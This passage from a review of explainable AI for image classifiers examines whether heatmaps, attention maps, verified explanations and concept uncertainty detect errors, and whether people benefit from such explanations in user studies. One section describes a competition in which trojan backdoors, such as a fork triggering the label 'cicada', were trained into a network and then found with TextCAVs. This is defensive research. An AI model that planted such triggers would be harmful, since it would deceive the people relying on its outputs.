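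The Hanoi result for the CNN shows that an explanation can make an error detector worse. At NIH, predictions with heatmaps more concentrated on the chest were slightly more often wrong after accounting for confidence, so the detector learned to treat concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi, such predictions were more often right, and the detector's AUROC fell by 0.023. Refitting the detector with Hanoi labels corrected its rule but gave no clear improvement. Much of the reversal probably came from a different mix of findings, since enrichment performed close to chance at both sites when Chapagai and colleagues looked at one finding at a time.

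In Hanoi, 57% of the CNN's positive calls were wrong. Keeping only the half with the largest margins lowered that share to 42%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment lowered it to 50%. At NIH, selecting by enrichment raised the share of wrong calls from 63.6% to 64.8%.

These results make sense given how the CNN's heatmap is computed. Before Grad-CAM removes the negative values, the map's values add up to the logit, apart from a constant. A confident false alarm comes from strong evidence for the finding, and that evidence usually lies in the chest, as it does for a true finding. Fewer than 3% of the CNN's positive calls had an enrichment below 1, so this measure could flag few heatmaps as suspicious. It also doesn't distinguish heat on the correct lung from heat on the wrong one. A stricter measure might do better, but it would require the expected location of each finding.

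Enrichment was somewhat more useful for missed findings. After Chapagai and colleagues refitted the detector with labels from Stanford, adding enrichment improved its AUROC by 0.030 for the CNN and 0.052 for the ViT. In missed findings, a concentrated heatmap often meant that the evidence fell just short of the threshold. But the gain depended on having local labels, which could instead be used to correct the thresholds. The CNN still ranked patients well at Stanford, but its threshold no longer suited the images, so its sensitivity to fluid in the lung tissue fell from 42% at NIH to under 1%.

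### Whether focused attention means a right answer

Mann, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*, found almost no correlation between the sharpness of a model's attention map and the correctness of its answer, although people often assume that a sharp map means a reliable answer. They tested three vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. They measured the entropy of the attention over the image, which is low when a few patches receive most of it, and counted the separate clusters of highly attended patches. Over 3,090 samples, the correlation with correctness was −0.012 for entropy and 0.001 for the number of clusters, neither significantly different from zero.

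In one example, a model answered that a dog on a surfboard was not wearing a collar, although the photograph showed a red one. Its attention was more focused than in 85% of cases, but its confidence was only 54.6%, so confidence would have been the better warning of the error.

The models' answers did depend on the attended patches. Masking the 30% of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points in one model and 11.3 in another. This result is consistent with the correlations near zero, because a model can need the information in a patch and still use it incorrectly.

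In another experiment, Mann and colleagues trained a small network to tell right answers from wrong ones, using the full attention maps from all 32 layers of one model, LLaVA-1.5, and answers they had marked themselves. It reached an AUROC of 0.725. Attention in that model therefore does contain information about errors, but this information can't be read from the sharpness of the map, and a user looking at the heatmap couldn't be expected to see it either.

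Confidence was a weak signal of a wrong answer on one benchmark, which asks whether a named object is in the image. Its AUROC was 0.53 to 0.55, compared with 0.50 for the simple attention measures. Asking the same question ten times and checking how often the answers agreed reached 0.78 to 0.81, but took ten times as much computation. On a benchmark of more general questions, confidence reached 0.89 for two of the three models.

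Mann and colleagues report that classifiers trained on the models' internal states performed best, with AUROCs of 0.956, 0.738 and 0.971 for the three models. These figures need checking because they are exactly the same on a benchmark of 1,000 yes-or-no questions and on one with 90 open-ended questions. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so at least one set of values may be a mistake. The models are also small and date from 2023 and 2024, so the attention results may not apply to current ones.

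### Scattered attention on brain scans

Sharma's study of brain tumours seems to support the opposite view, though only from visual inspection of attention maps. He reports that when a network was wrong, its attention tended to scatter across the scan or move off the tumour. He made the maps with Grad-CAM for a ResNet-50 and attention rollout for a ViT. All eight published maps show correctly classified scans, and he didn't measure how scattered the attention was in the others.

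Even if the observation is right, it doesn't show that attention is a better signal of errors than confidence. Sharma adds that the scattered maps belonged to the scans on which the network was already uncertain. To measure that uncertainty, he ran each scan through the network 20 times, switching off a random selection of features each time, and calculated the entropy of the average probabilities. Passing the most uncertain 5% of scans to a radiologist, chosen without using the attention maps, raised accuracy on the rest from about 96% to 98%. About 56 of the 1,112 test scans therefore contained roughly half of the errors.

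The result comes from one public collection without patient identifiers. Sharma put nearly identical images in the same set when he divided the collection, after an earlier random split had inflated accuracy to 98.9%. Different scans of the same patient could still have ended up in both the training and test sets, which would make the uncertainty look more reliable than it would be for new patients.

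### The size of a guaranteed explanation

Explanations with a mathematical guarantee are a more promising signal. In *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) look for a set of pixels that, if left unchanged, guarantees that no change of up to a chosen size ε in all the other pixels can alter the prediction. The set is minimal, meaning that the guarantee fails if any pixel in it is allowed to change too. Their method, VeriX+, uses software that proves such statements about a network instead of testing examples.

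For a simple network that classifies handwritten digits, with ε set to 5% of the brightness range, the explanations averaged 177 of the 784 pixels when the predicted label was right and 399 when it was wrong. A likely reason is that when the network is wrong, it often rates another digit as almost equally probable. Small changes to a few pixels can then change the prediction, so the explanation has to hold more pixels fixed.

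This would also make explanation size similar to confidence, which is low for close calls too. Wu and colleagues compared the two on 500 right and 500 wrong predictions for digits, and again for traffic signs. They describe explanation size as competitive with softmax confidence. Classifiers that used both signals identified 82% of the test cases correctly for digits and 73% for traffic signs, where guessing would give about 50%.

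Explanation size worked better for detecting unfamiliar images. When Wu and colleagues gave a digit-recognition network pictures of traffic signs or everyday objects, explanation size separated them from digits with AUROCs of 0.98 and 0.93, higher than softmax confidence achieved.

Explanations with this guarantee are slow to compute. Even with the faster search, one explanation took an average of 42 seconds for a small CNN trained on digits and about four minutes for one trained on traffic signs. Softmax confidence takes no extra time, so explanation size is hard to justify as an error detector when it is merely competitive with confidence.

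## Uncertainty measured concept by concept

In the bottleneck example with the two blackbirds, the model chose Brewer's blackbird with a softmax confidence of 79%. A birdwatcher can tell from this number that the label may be wrong, but not whether to check the wing or the eye. She might check the eye, because "yellow eye" scored 0.5, but the more damaging mistake was in the wing, where feathers hid the red patch and the model scored "red wing" at only 0.1. An uncertainty score for each concept can direct people to doubtful evidence, provided that it is high for the concepts the detector gets wrong.

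### Ranking concepts to find wrong labels

*Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (Nguyen, Li and Peng, 2025) presents ORCA, a method that detects failures from concept scores without any training. A language model lists K visual concepts for each class, such as "humps on back" for a camel. CLIP scores the image against every concept of every class, and ORCA keeps the K highest scores. If the image clearly shows a camel, most of those scores should be for camel concepts. A mixture of concepts from several classes suggests a mistake.

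The simple version, ORCA-B, predicts the class with the most concepts in the top K and uses that class's share of the K places as the confidence. ORCA-R gives higher places more weight. The weight of place i is

wᵢ = log(K + 2 − i) / Σⱼ log(K + 2 − j)

With K = 3, the weights are 0.44, 0.35 and 0.22. If the red-winged blackbird's concepts take two of the three places, ORCA-B gives a confidence of 0.67 whichever two they are. ORCA-R gives 0.78 for the first two places and 0.56 for the last two.

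Nguyen and colleagues compared ORCA with three ways of classifying with CLIP: using the class name, averaging several prompts, and averaging each class's concept scores. They paired each method in turn with softmax confidence and two other scores based on the class probabilities, which made nine baselines. The table shows results with a ViT backbone for ImageNet and for EuroSAT, a ten-class set of satellite images. "Errors accepted" is the share of wrong labels that pass when the threshold accepts 95% of the right ones.

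| Method | ImageNet, AUROC | ImageNet, errors accepted | EuroSAT, AUROC | EuroSAT, errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class name, softmax | 0.794 | 72.9% | 0.764 | 80.2% |
| Averaged concepts, softmax | 0.808 | 71.3% | 0.739 | 77.5% |
| ORCA-B | 0.808 | 69.2% | 0.762 | 77.8% |
| ORCA-R | 0.809 | 71.7% | 0.776 | 71.3% |

The headline improvements of 3.7% on ImageNet and 9% on EuroSAT are percentage-point reductions in the share of errors accepted, comparing the better version of ORCA on each dataset with the class-name baseline. That baseline is also a different classifier, with 58% accuracy on ImageNet compared with ORCA's 63%. Averaged concepts with softmax confidence are a fairer comparison because they use the same kind of evidence and reach the same accuracy. ORCA-R's AUROC was only 0.001 higher than theirs on ImageNet, though it was 0.036 higher on EuroSAT. With a CNN backbone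 on EuroSAT, ORCA-R accepted 86.4% of errors, the same as averaged concepts, although Nguyen and colleagues write that it beat all baselines on every measure for satellite images.

The ranking can also make an error easier to understand. In one photograph, CLIP misclassified a ship beside a road as a car, and the top concepts included "four wheels" and "cargo area". These concepts show which classes compete, but not that CLIP detected wheels. Kazmierczak and colleagues found that CLIP's score for a part depends much more on the class than on whether the part is visible, so "four wheels" may only mean that the scene looks like one with a car.

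### Giving each concept a distribution

Uncertainty can enter a CBM through its training labels. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (2023) studies models trained on concept labels that are probabilities instead of yes-or-no values. An annotator who thinks a wing is probably red could record 0.7.

Probabilistic CBMs, also from 2023, build the uncertainty into the detector. In the form that *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* gives, the network computes a mean μ and a variance σ² for each concept from the image's features a. It then draws a number η and turns it into a score between 0 and 1:

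η ~ N(μ(a), σ²(a)), score = 1/(1 + e^(−η))

Suppose μ is 0 for both "red wing" and "yellow eye", so both have a typical score of 0.5. If σ is 0.1 for the wing, about two thirds of its samples lie between 0.48 and 0.52. If σ is 2 for the eye, the same share lies between 0.12 and 0.88. The user can see from this wider spread that the eye's score of 0.5 is poorly determined. A later variant, the stochastic CBM, also models how concepts vary together, which makes corrections more efficient.

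The spread doesn't show why the score is uncertain. The eye may be out of focus, or the training images may have included too few eyes from that angle.

### Three detectors and one red wing

Using several detectors can help separate these causes. Suppose three detectors score "red wing" in two photographs, and the average score is 0.5 for both. In the first, taken in poor light, all three give 0.5. In the second, of a bird in an unusual pose, they give 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95.

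As with the five "grey legs" scores earlier, the entropy of the average score splits into an aleatoric part, which is the average of the detectors' own entropies, and an epistemic remainder. For the dim photograph, each detector's entropy is 0.69, so the average is 0.69 and the remainder is 0. For the unusual pose, the entropies are 0.20, 0.69 and 0.20, which average 0.36 and leave an epistemic remainder of 0.33.

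The remedy for the dim photograph is a better photograph, while training on more birds in unusual poses might resolve the disagreement about the second photograph. But choosing a remedy this way depends on reliable scores. If all three detectors were overconfident and gave the dim wing 0.95, the total uncertainty would be 0.20 and the epistemic part 0, although the wing would be just as hard to see.

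### A separate output for ambiguity

*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) presents CREDENCE, which computes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty from different sources. Five small concept heads share one frozen encoder. For each concept, their lowest and highest scores form a probability interval, and the variance of their scores is the epistemic uncertainty. The aleatoric uncertainty is a separate output that predicts how much human annotators would disagree about the concept.

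For the bird in the unusual pose, three such heads would give an interval from 0.05 to 0.95 and a variance of 0.135. With a linear classifier, the resulting range of class scores can be computed exactly. In the blackbird example, with "yellow eye" at 0.5, the red-winged blackbird leads Brewer's blackbird by 7r − 2, where r is the "red wing" score. This lead lies between −1.65 and 4.65, so the "red wing" score alone could decide the label.

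CREDENCE computes a separate interval for each class's logit, which can make the ranking of two classes look uncertain when it isn't. Uncertainty about "black body" would widen the intervals of both species, but it couldn't change which species has the higher logit, because the concept has the same weight for both. An interval for the difference between the logits avoids this problem.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested CREDENCE only on text. On a set of restaurant reviews, epistemic uncertainty correlated with errors at 0.29, compared with 0.19 for an ensemble of five ordinary CBMs. Aleatoric uncertainty correlated with the share of annotators who marked a concept as unknown at 0.79, compared with 0.36 for the ensemble. The aleatoric advantage comes from the training labels, since CREDENCE's correlation also fell to 0.36 without the ambiguity output. Predicting human disagreement therefore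 requires examples of it. CUB records how certain its annotators were, so it could supply similar labels for images.

The model was right on 86% of reviews with low epistemic and high aleatoric uncertainty, but on only 57% of those with high epistemic and low aleatoric uncertainty. Ambiguity was therefore no sign of error, and a system that sent every ambiguous review to a person would mostly send reviews the model had already got right.

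The evidence on corrections is much weaker. Mukherjee and colleagues report that correcting the five concepts with the highest aleatoric uncertainty raised accuracy by 18.7 percentage points on the restaurant reviews, while choosing by epistemic uncertainty raised it by 6.4. But that dataset has only four concepts, so both choices should have corrected all four. On film reviews they report a gain of 19.1 points, which is impossible for a model that starts at around 90%. These results can't support their advice to correct ambiguous concepts first.

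### Prediction sets from concept distances

A classifier can also express uncertainty by returning several labels. Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*, give each class a prototype, which here is a learned list of the concepts that should be present (1) or absent (0). If ĉₖ is the predicted score of concept k and p_{j,k} is its value in the prototype of class j, the distance is

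d(ĉ, pⱼ) = Σₖ |ĉₖ − p_{j,k}|

| Concept | Score | Red-winged prototype | Difference | Brewer's prototype | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red wing | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Black body | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Yellow eye | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Distance | | | 1.5 | | 0.7 |

The nearest prototype is Brewer's, and most of the remaining distance comes from the eye. The table shows the user this directly, but it also makes the mistaken wing score look like good evidence for Brewer's.

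Conformal prediction turns these distances into sets of labels. The user measures the distance from each labeled calibration image to the prototype of its true class, then finds the threshold that 95% of the distances don't exceed, with a small correction for the number of images. For a new photograph, the set contains every class within the threshold. A threshold of 1.6 would give both blackbirds, 1.0 would give only Brewer's, and 0.5 would give an empty set, meaning the photograph fits no class well.

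The set is guaranteed to contain the true label with a probability of at least 95%. This probability is an average over images, so coverage could be 99% for common species and 60% for a rare one. The guarantee holds even if the concept scores are wrong, though bad scores would lead to larger sets. It requires exchangeability, the assumption that reordering the calibration images and the new image wouldn't change their joint distribution. A new camera or region can break this assumption, and coverage may then fall without any sign of it in the sets.

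On CUB, Zhang and colleagues report that 95.0% of the sets contained the right species, but also that 53.3% of the sets were empty. An empty set can't contain the right species, so the first figure must leave out the empty sets, and coverage over all the test photographs was only about 44%. One possible explanation for the low coverage is that the detector fitted the calibration images better than the test images, which would make the threshold too strict. They note that accuracy was much lower on the test images than on the training images.

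Running the same procedure with logistic regression, using one minus the class probability as the distance, amounts to a comparison with softmax confidence. Logistic regression left 29.5% of the sets empty, and 92.1% of the others contained the right species, so coverage was about 65%. When used to reject doubtful photographs, the prototypes accepted 47% of all photographs with an error rate of 5%, and logistic regression accepted about 70% with an error rate of 8%. These figures don't show which method ranks errors better, because the two were not compared at the same acceptance rate.

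### A guarantee for machine-written concept labels

Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, apply a related guarantee to the labels that a CBM learns from. In their method, ULCBM, GPT-3 lists concepts for each class, and the object detector Grounding DINO looks for them in the training images and gives each detection a confidence t. ULCBM keeps a concept if t ≥ 1 − λ, so a larger λ keeps more concepts. It chooses λ by measuring three losses on a calibration set:

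- Discriminability compares the kept concepts' similarity to the image with that of other classes' concepts.
- Coverage measures how well the kept concepts represent the whole list for the class.
- Diversity measures how much the kept concepts differ from one another.

For each loss, the user sets a limit α. With N calibration images, ULCBM finds the smallest λ for which the average loss is at most

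α − (1 − α)/N

and then uses the largest of the three values. With α = 0.2 and N = 1,000, the average loss on the calibration images has to be at most 0.1992. If new images are exchangeable with these, the expected loss on a new image is at most 0.2.

This doesn't guarantee that any label is correct. Adding a concept to the set can never raise any of the three losses, even if the concept isn't in the photograph. In one example, Li and Huai credit the discriminability criterion with removing the false concept "yellow eyes". But keeping "yellow eyes" would have lowered that loss or left it the same, so only the detector's low confidence could have removed it. A false concept that the detector finds with high confidence would stay.

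Li and Huai report keeping the discriminability loss within a limit of 0.7 on CUB, which is also hard to reconcile with the formula. Discriminability divides the similarity of one class's kept concepts by the total for all other classes. CLIP's similarities vary little, so with 200 bird species and concept lists of similar length, the loss could hardly fall below 0.99. Li and Huai also measured the losses on the same calibration images they had used to set the threshold, so meeting the limits there is weak evidence about new images.

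ULCBM's accuracy on CUB was 75.5%, compared with 74.4% for VLG-CBM. Its accuracy on the hardest species rose from 20% to 25% when the method pasted image patches showing rare concepts into other training photographs. Pasting in these patches may help a CBM learn rare concepts, but it doesn't show when a particular label is wrong.

### Low uncertainty about hidden concepts

Concept uncertainty can be misleading when training teaches a detector to be certain about things it can't see. Training usually crops photographs at random, and a photograph keeps the label "red wing" even if the crop has removed the wing. Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, address this with a loss that treats the dataset's labels as preferable to the model's own guesses, but not necessarily correct. The model samples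 concept values c′ from its predictions, and the loss compares them with the labels c:

L = −log sigmoid(log π(c|x) − log π(c′|x))

Here π(c|x) is the probability that the model gives to c for image x. If the sample matches the label, the model learns nothing from it. When the model gives a label the probability p, the usual loss changes the label's score in proportion to 1 − p, while the new loss changes it in proportion to (1 − p)² on average. At p = 0.9 this factor falls from 0.1 to 0.01, so training pushes the model less strongly towards complete certainty. At p = 0.1 it falls only from 0.9 to 0.81, so a label that the model considers unlikely still has almost its full effect.

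On CUB, the new loss raised a CBM's accuracy from 75.3% to 80.0%. Penaloza and colleagues also tested it after adding errors to the labels, more often where the annotators had been less sure. Accuracy was then 79.3% with the new loss and 73.3% with the usual one.

They also compared the uncertainty of three models for the white underparts of one bird. When they covered the underparts, the ordinary CBM scored the concept at 0.01, meaning almost certainly absent. The preference-trained model scored it at 0.53, and its uncertainty was higher than for any other version of the photograph. But its uncertainty was already 0.82 out of 1 for the original photograph, where the underparts were visible. The probabilistic CBM's uncertainty rose only slightly, from 0.68 for the original photograph to 0.76 for a closer crop. In further examples, which they describe as limited in scope, Penaloza and colleagues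 found that probabilistic CBMs often had low uncertainty for visually ambiguous concepts.

These examples show that giving a concept a variance doesn't ensure that the variance is high when the concept is hard to see. When uncertainty was used to decide which concepts to correct first, preference-trained models did better than probabilistic CBMs on CUB, but on a collection of animal photographs the probabilistic CBMs overtook them after about eight corrections.

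### Concept uncertainty, softmax confidence and new images

How well concept uncertainty predicts a wrong label depends on the source of the uncertainty. In *Tell Me How Sure You Are*, Chatterjee, Buyukates and Ghosh (2026) gave language models a list of an image's attributes and asked for the image's class. They tested whether uncertainty about the attributes could identify wrong answers. With human annotators' certainty on CUB, the AUROC was close to chance, at 0.56 for one model and 0.47 for another. With a vision-language model's scores on photographs of four kinds of places, the AUROC was 0.80 and 0.82, though this test used only 80 photographs.

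They also tested whether the language models used the scores. On the photographs of places, Qwen3-32B had an F1 (a measure of accuracy, averaged over the classes) of 0.39 without the scores, 0.66 with them and 0.46 when they were attached to the wrong attributes. The scores therefore helped most when they were attached to the right attributes. However, they measure how well an attribute matches the image, so a low score may mean that the attribute is absent rather than uncertain. Some of the improvement probably comes from this extra evidence about what the image shows.

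Among the image methods, only ORCA was compared directly with softmax confidence at detecting wrong labels, and its advantage on ImageNet nearly disappears when both use concepts. CREDENCE's main comparison includes ensembles and temperature scaling but not plain softmax confidence. Penaloza and colleagues compared their uncertainty estimates with those of other CBMs, and ULCBM doesn't score individual decisions. For these methods, the results don't show that concept uncertainty would catch errors that the softmax misses.

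There is even less evidence about distribution shift. Nguyen and colleagues treat satellite images as unfamiliar to CLIP, but they didn't compare familiar and altered versions of the same task. Zhang and colleagues changed up to half of the concept scores at random, and their prototypes kept more of their accuracy than logistic regression did. Real blur or a new camera would probably shift many related scores together, which is harder to average out. Heads that share a frozen encoder, as in CREDENCE, could also give the same wrong answer if the encoder maps an unfamiliar image to familiar features.

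A user who moves one of these methods to a new hospital or region therefore needs labelled images from there to recalibrate the prediction sets and to check whether concept uncertainty adds information beyond softmax confidence. Without those images, the 95% guarantee no longer applies, and low concept uncertainty isn't a good reason to skip a human check.

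## What people can do with these explanations

A person checking a network's labels can catch errors only if the network's explanations are useful to her. Researchers often call concepts, prototypes and heatmaps human-understandable, but few test whether people understand them. Tomczyk and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 1% of papers on explainable AI test their explanations on people.

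The existing experiments measure which explanation people prefer, whether they can predict the network's output, whether they can spot its errors, and whether they do their own task better. A good result on one measure doesn't guarantee a good result on another. A birdwatcher may like an explanation that lists "red wing" and "black body", and correctly predict that the network will answer "red-winged blackbird", without noticing that the bird is a tricolored blackbird.

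For the fourth measure, a study also has to test people with the network's label alone. Suppose the birdwatcher correctly identifies 70 of 100 birds unaided and the network identifies 80. If she copies the network's labels, she gets 80 right with or without an explanation. A study that only compared her unaided answers with her answers after seeing both the label and the explanation would wrongly attribute the ten extra correct answers to the explanation.

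### Predicting the network's output

*CRAFT* (2023) tested whether discovered concepts help people predict a classifier's output. In each of three sessions, participants studied a few images with the classifier's predictions and explanations, then predicted its output for new images. One classifier distinguished huskies from wolves and had a bias for participants to discover. Another sorted leaves by features that untrained people find hard to see, and the third often confused red foxes with kit foxes. The table shows the share of participants' predictions that were correct, averaged over the sessions.

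| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Plain gradients | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| ACE | 71.0% | 78.6% | 47.0% |
| CRAFT | 94.5% | 86.1% | 52.2% |

CRAFT helped most with the biased classifier, perhaps because a short list of concepts can convey one simple rule well. It scored 84.8% on that task without the heatmaps that locate each concept. On the leaves, CRAFT was only about one point better than the best heatmap method. On the foxes, people did worse with CRAFT than with no explanation, and their accuracy fell from 56.5% in the first session to 49.4% in the last, about the 50% expected from guessing.

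In a separate experiment, people looked at five image crops and picked the one that didn't share a concept with the others. Machine-learning experts succeeded 70% of the time and other participants 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. CRAFT's concepts therefore look coherent to people, but this test didn't involve the classifier's predictions.

Accuracy also leaves out how much effort an explanation takes to use. Schmidt and Biessmann (2019), in *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems*, combined accuracy and speed in the information transfer rate

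I(H; M) / t

where I(H; M) is the mutual information between people's answers H and the model's predictions M, and t is the average time per answer. For two equally common classes, a person who matches the model every time in ten seconds scores 0.1 bits per second. One who matches it 90% of the time in four seconds scores 0.13, so the measure can favour quick, careless answers. Their experiments used book descriptions and film reviews instead of images, and they report that explanations more than doubled people's productivity.

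Their measure of trust divides this rate by the corresponding rate for the true labels Y. The time cancels, leaving I(H; M)/I(H; Y). A value above 1 means that people's answers carry more information about the model's predictions than about the true labels, which may be a sign of too much trust.

Tomczyk and colleagues ran a pilot study of IsoPartFormer, the network that encodes each part of a bird separately, with 33 people. Participants chose the true species from four candidates, predicted the network's decision on photographs from CUB, and rated their confidence.

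| Explanation | True species chosen | Network's decision predicted | Average confidence, right answers | Average confidence, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 40.4% | 38.4% | 2.70 | 2.34 |
| ProtoViT | 39.4% | 46.5% | 2.51 | 2.42 |
| PDiscoFormer | 25.3% | 33.3% | 2.40 | 2.54 |
| IsoPartFormer | 43.4% | 51.5% | 2.95 | 2.32 |

IsoPartFormer scored highest on both tasks, but Tomczyk and colleagues report a significant difference only from PDiscoFormer (p = 0.02). All the percentages in the two task columns match counts out of 99, which suggests that each person did three trials per method. People would then have predicted IsoPartFormer's decision 51 times and the decision explained by Grad-CAM 38 times. If the trials were independent, a 95% confidence interval for this 13-point lead would run from about −1 to 27 points.

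The part-based explanations also come from different networks, and one network may be easier to predict than another. The pilot gives a reason to run a larger study, but it can't show that more faithful explanations are easier to use.

### Spotting wrong predictions and hidden faults

*HIVE* (2021) tested whether explanations help people tell right predictions from wrong ones. Nearly 1,000 people took part, and the study covered Grad-CAM, BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree. The explanations increased people's trust even when the prediction was wrong, and they weren't distinct enough for people to tell which predictions were right.

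A likely reason is that these explanations show the evidence for whichever class the network predicted. ProtoPNet always finds a best-matching region for each prototype, so even a wrong label comes with a training patch and an image region that the network scores as similar to it. Users have to judge whether the two are similar enough, without an example of a bad match for comparison.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that HIVE's questions give unreliable answers because they ask people to rate vague qualities on a fine scale. It also objects that HIVE sorts the prototypes by class and hides the similarity scores, although the network compares scores across classes. Hiding the scores could matter because they show how close each match is, but this objection applies only to the prototype networks, so it can't explain the results for Grad-CAM and BagNet.

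Concepts may be more useful for finding a general fault in a network than for checking one prediction. Nicolson (2024), in *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging*, describes a competition to find trojans, faults that the organisers deliberately trained into a network. One trojan made the network answer "cicada" for about 31% of photographs containing a fork. Nicolson's entry, TextCAVs, uses a learned linear map to convert CLIP's text vector for a word into a concept activation vector (CAV), so it needs no example pictures. For each faulty class, TextCAVs listed the five concepts whose influence rose most compared with a clean network.

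For 12 of the trojans, 100 crowd-workers saw only these lists and chose the trigger from eight options. On average, 29% chose correctly, compared with 12.5% for guessing, and the rate for individual trojans ranged from 8% to 74%. For four secret triggers, Nicolson's team could test further words whenever something in a list looked odd. They found all four: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant.

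The second result suggests that people benefit from being able to ask follow-up questions, but the two tests differed in other ways too. The people searching were specialists who had built the method. The secret triggers were all ordinary objects, which TextCAVs detects best. The organisers had also already revealed which classes were faulty, information that an engineer with an untested network wouldn't have.

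### Estimating the age of a fetus

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of a model's estimate from that of its explanation. Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated gestational age by eye from ultrasound images of the fetal head. Sonographers are not trained to do this, and normally measure the head and consult a growth chart.

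The model was a ProtoPNet with 13 age ranges, most of them about two weeks wide. Participants saw only the image in the first of three stages, the image and the model's estimate in the second, and the model's explanation as well in the third. The explanation consisted of regions in training images that the model rated as similar to regions in the new one. The four prototypes shown accounted for an average of 80% of the model's reasoning. Each stage used 65 images, and the stages were at least 24 hours apart.

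| Measure | Image only | With estimate | With estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Answers within the model's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Weight of advice | | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Appropriate reliance | | 65.8% | 69.2% |
| Confidence, 1 to 5 | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| "I trust the algorithm", 1 to 5 | | 3.30 | 3.00 |

The model's estimate significantly lowered the participants' error (p = 0.008), but the explanation did not significantly change it further (p = 0.6). Of the measures in the table, only confidence changed significantly between the last two stages. The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days, so the participants would have done better on average by copying its estimates.

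The weight of advice measures how far a person moves towards the model:

(first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate)

If a sonographer first estimates 24 weeks, the model predicts 28 and she changes her estimate to 27, the weight is 0.75. Her reliance is appropriate if she moves closer to the model's prediction when it is more accurate than her first estimate, or doesn't move closer when it is less accurate. Here, her change would be appropriate if the true age were 27 weeks, but over-reliance if it were 25.

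Nicolson and colleagues acknowledge that this definition ignores whether the final answer improved. For example, a sonographer might first estimate 24 weeks, see the model's estimate of 29, and settle on 26. If the true age is 26 weeks, she is exactly right, but her answer still counts as over-reliance.

The effect of explanations varied widely between participants. According to the table of individual results in Nicolson's thesis, explanations reduced the error of six participants, by up to 7.1 days, and increased that of the other four, by up to 4.6 days. The 95% confidence interval for the average effect, calculated from these ten changes, runs from an improvement of about 4.5 days to a worsening of about 1.7 days. The study was therefore too small to rule out either a useful benefit or a slight harm.

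Participants who said afterwards that the explanations had helped them tended to improve more (the correlation between reported helpfulness and change in error was −0.74). But nothing the researchers knew beforehand, including age and experience, predicted who would benefit, so a hospital couldn't use these results to decide which sonographers should see explanations.

The thesis concludes that explanations can lower trust and performance if they don't match the way users reason. In comments that fit this account, one participant wrote that the highlighted areas "often bore no relationship to the test image", and another lost interest in the model's opinion. The later journal article reports no significant effect on trust and presents the mismatch only as a hypothesis. Agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" rose from 2.5 to 3.1, but this could be chance (p = 0.084).

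The comments also don't show what caused a mismatch. The model may have used features that sonographers ignore, or the heatmaps may have wrongly located the features it used. In the first stage, participants marked the regions they found useful. Comparing those regions with the heatmaps would test more directly whether a mismatch affects trust.

Everyone completed the stages in the same order, so practice could have contributed to the small improvement in the third stage. Comparison with a second group that repeated the task with estimates alone could have separated the effect of practice from that of the explanations.

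### Changing concepts to understand a model

Concept bottleneck models (CBMs) let people follow up on an explanation by changing a concept score and seeing how the prediction changes. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) studied how lay participants use this option. Nearly 75% of the changes they made with accurate models switched a concept between present and absent, and the participants who used these models eventually remembered the concepts better. Participants made more changes, including reversals, with an inaccurate model.

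Participants made fewer changes as the study went on, which the paper interprets as a sign they had learned how the model behaved. They might also have become tired or lost interest. Participants said they gave little weight to the model's predictions and preferred their own judgement, so understanding the model better may not have affected their decisions.

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) reviews earlier user studies and finds that people often rate concept explanations as informative and easy to interpret. The evidence that these explanations improve decisions is weaker. In one study, interacting with concepts seemed to improve the joint performance of people and the model, especially when the model was less accurate. But the study lacked comparison conditions with no support, with only the label, and with concepts that people couldn't change,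 so the improvement could have come from the label, the concepts or the option to change them. Another study measured how much people improved at working unaided, which tests concepts as a training tool rather than as help with a decision.

None of these user studies tested the class-specific attention maps of networks such as INTR and Prompt-CAM. It is still unknown whether people can use those maps to predict a network's output or catch its errors.

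### Ratings from a panel of models

Experiments with people are slow, so Karadag, Oklan and colleagues (2026), in *CBX-Bench*, use a panel of five multimodal models to rate CBM explanations. Each model sees the photograph, the true class, the predicted class and the five concepts that contributed most, with their weights. It gives a score from 1 to 9, and the benchmark converts the sum to a scale from 0 to 1:

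(sum of the five scores − 5) / 40

Scores of 7, 6, 8, 5 and 7 add up to 33, for a rating of 0.7.

To check the panel against people, Karadag and colleagues collected 2,700 judgements, mostly from students. Three people compared each of 900 pairs of explanations, either choosing the more useful one or rating the two equally good or equally bad. All three agreed on only 31% of the pairs, and 12% had no majority.

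| Comparisons | Panel's agreement with people | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| People preferred one explanation | 70.7% | 50% |
| Ties included | 56.9% | 34.9% |
| All three people preferred the same one | 83.3% | 50% |

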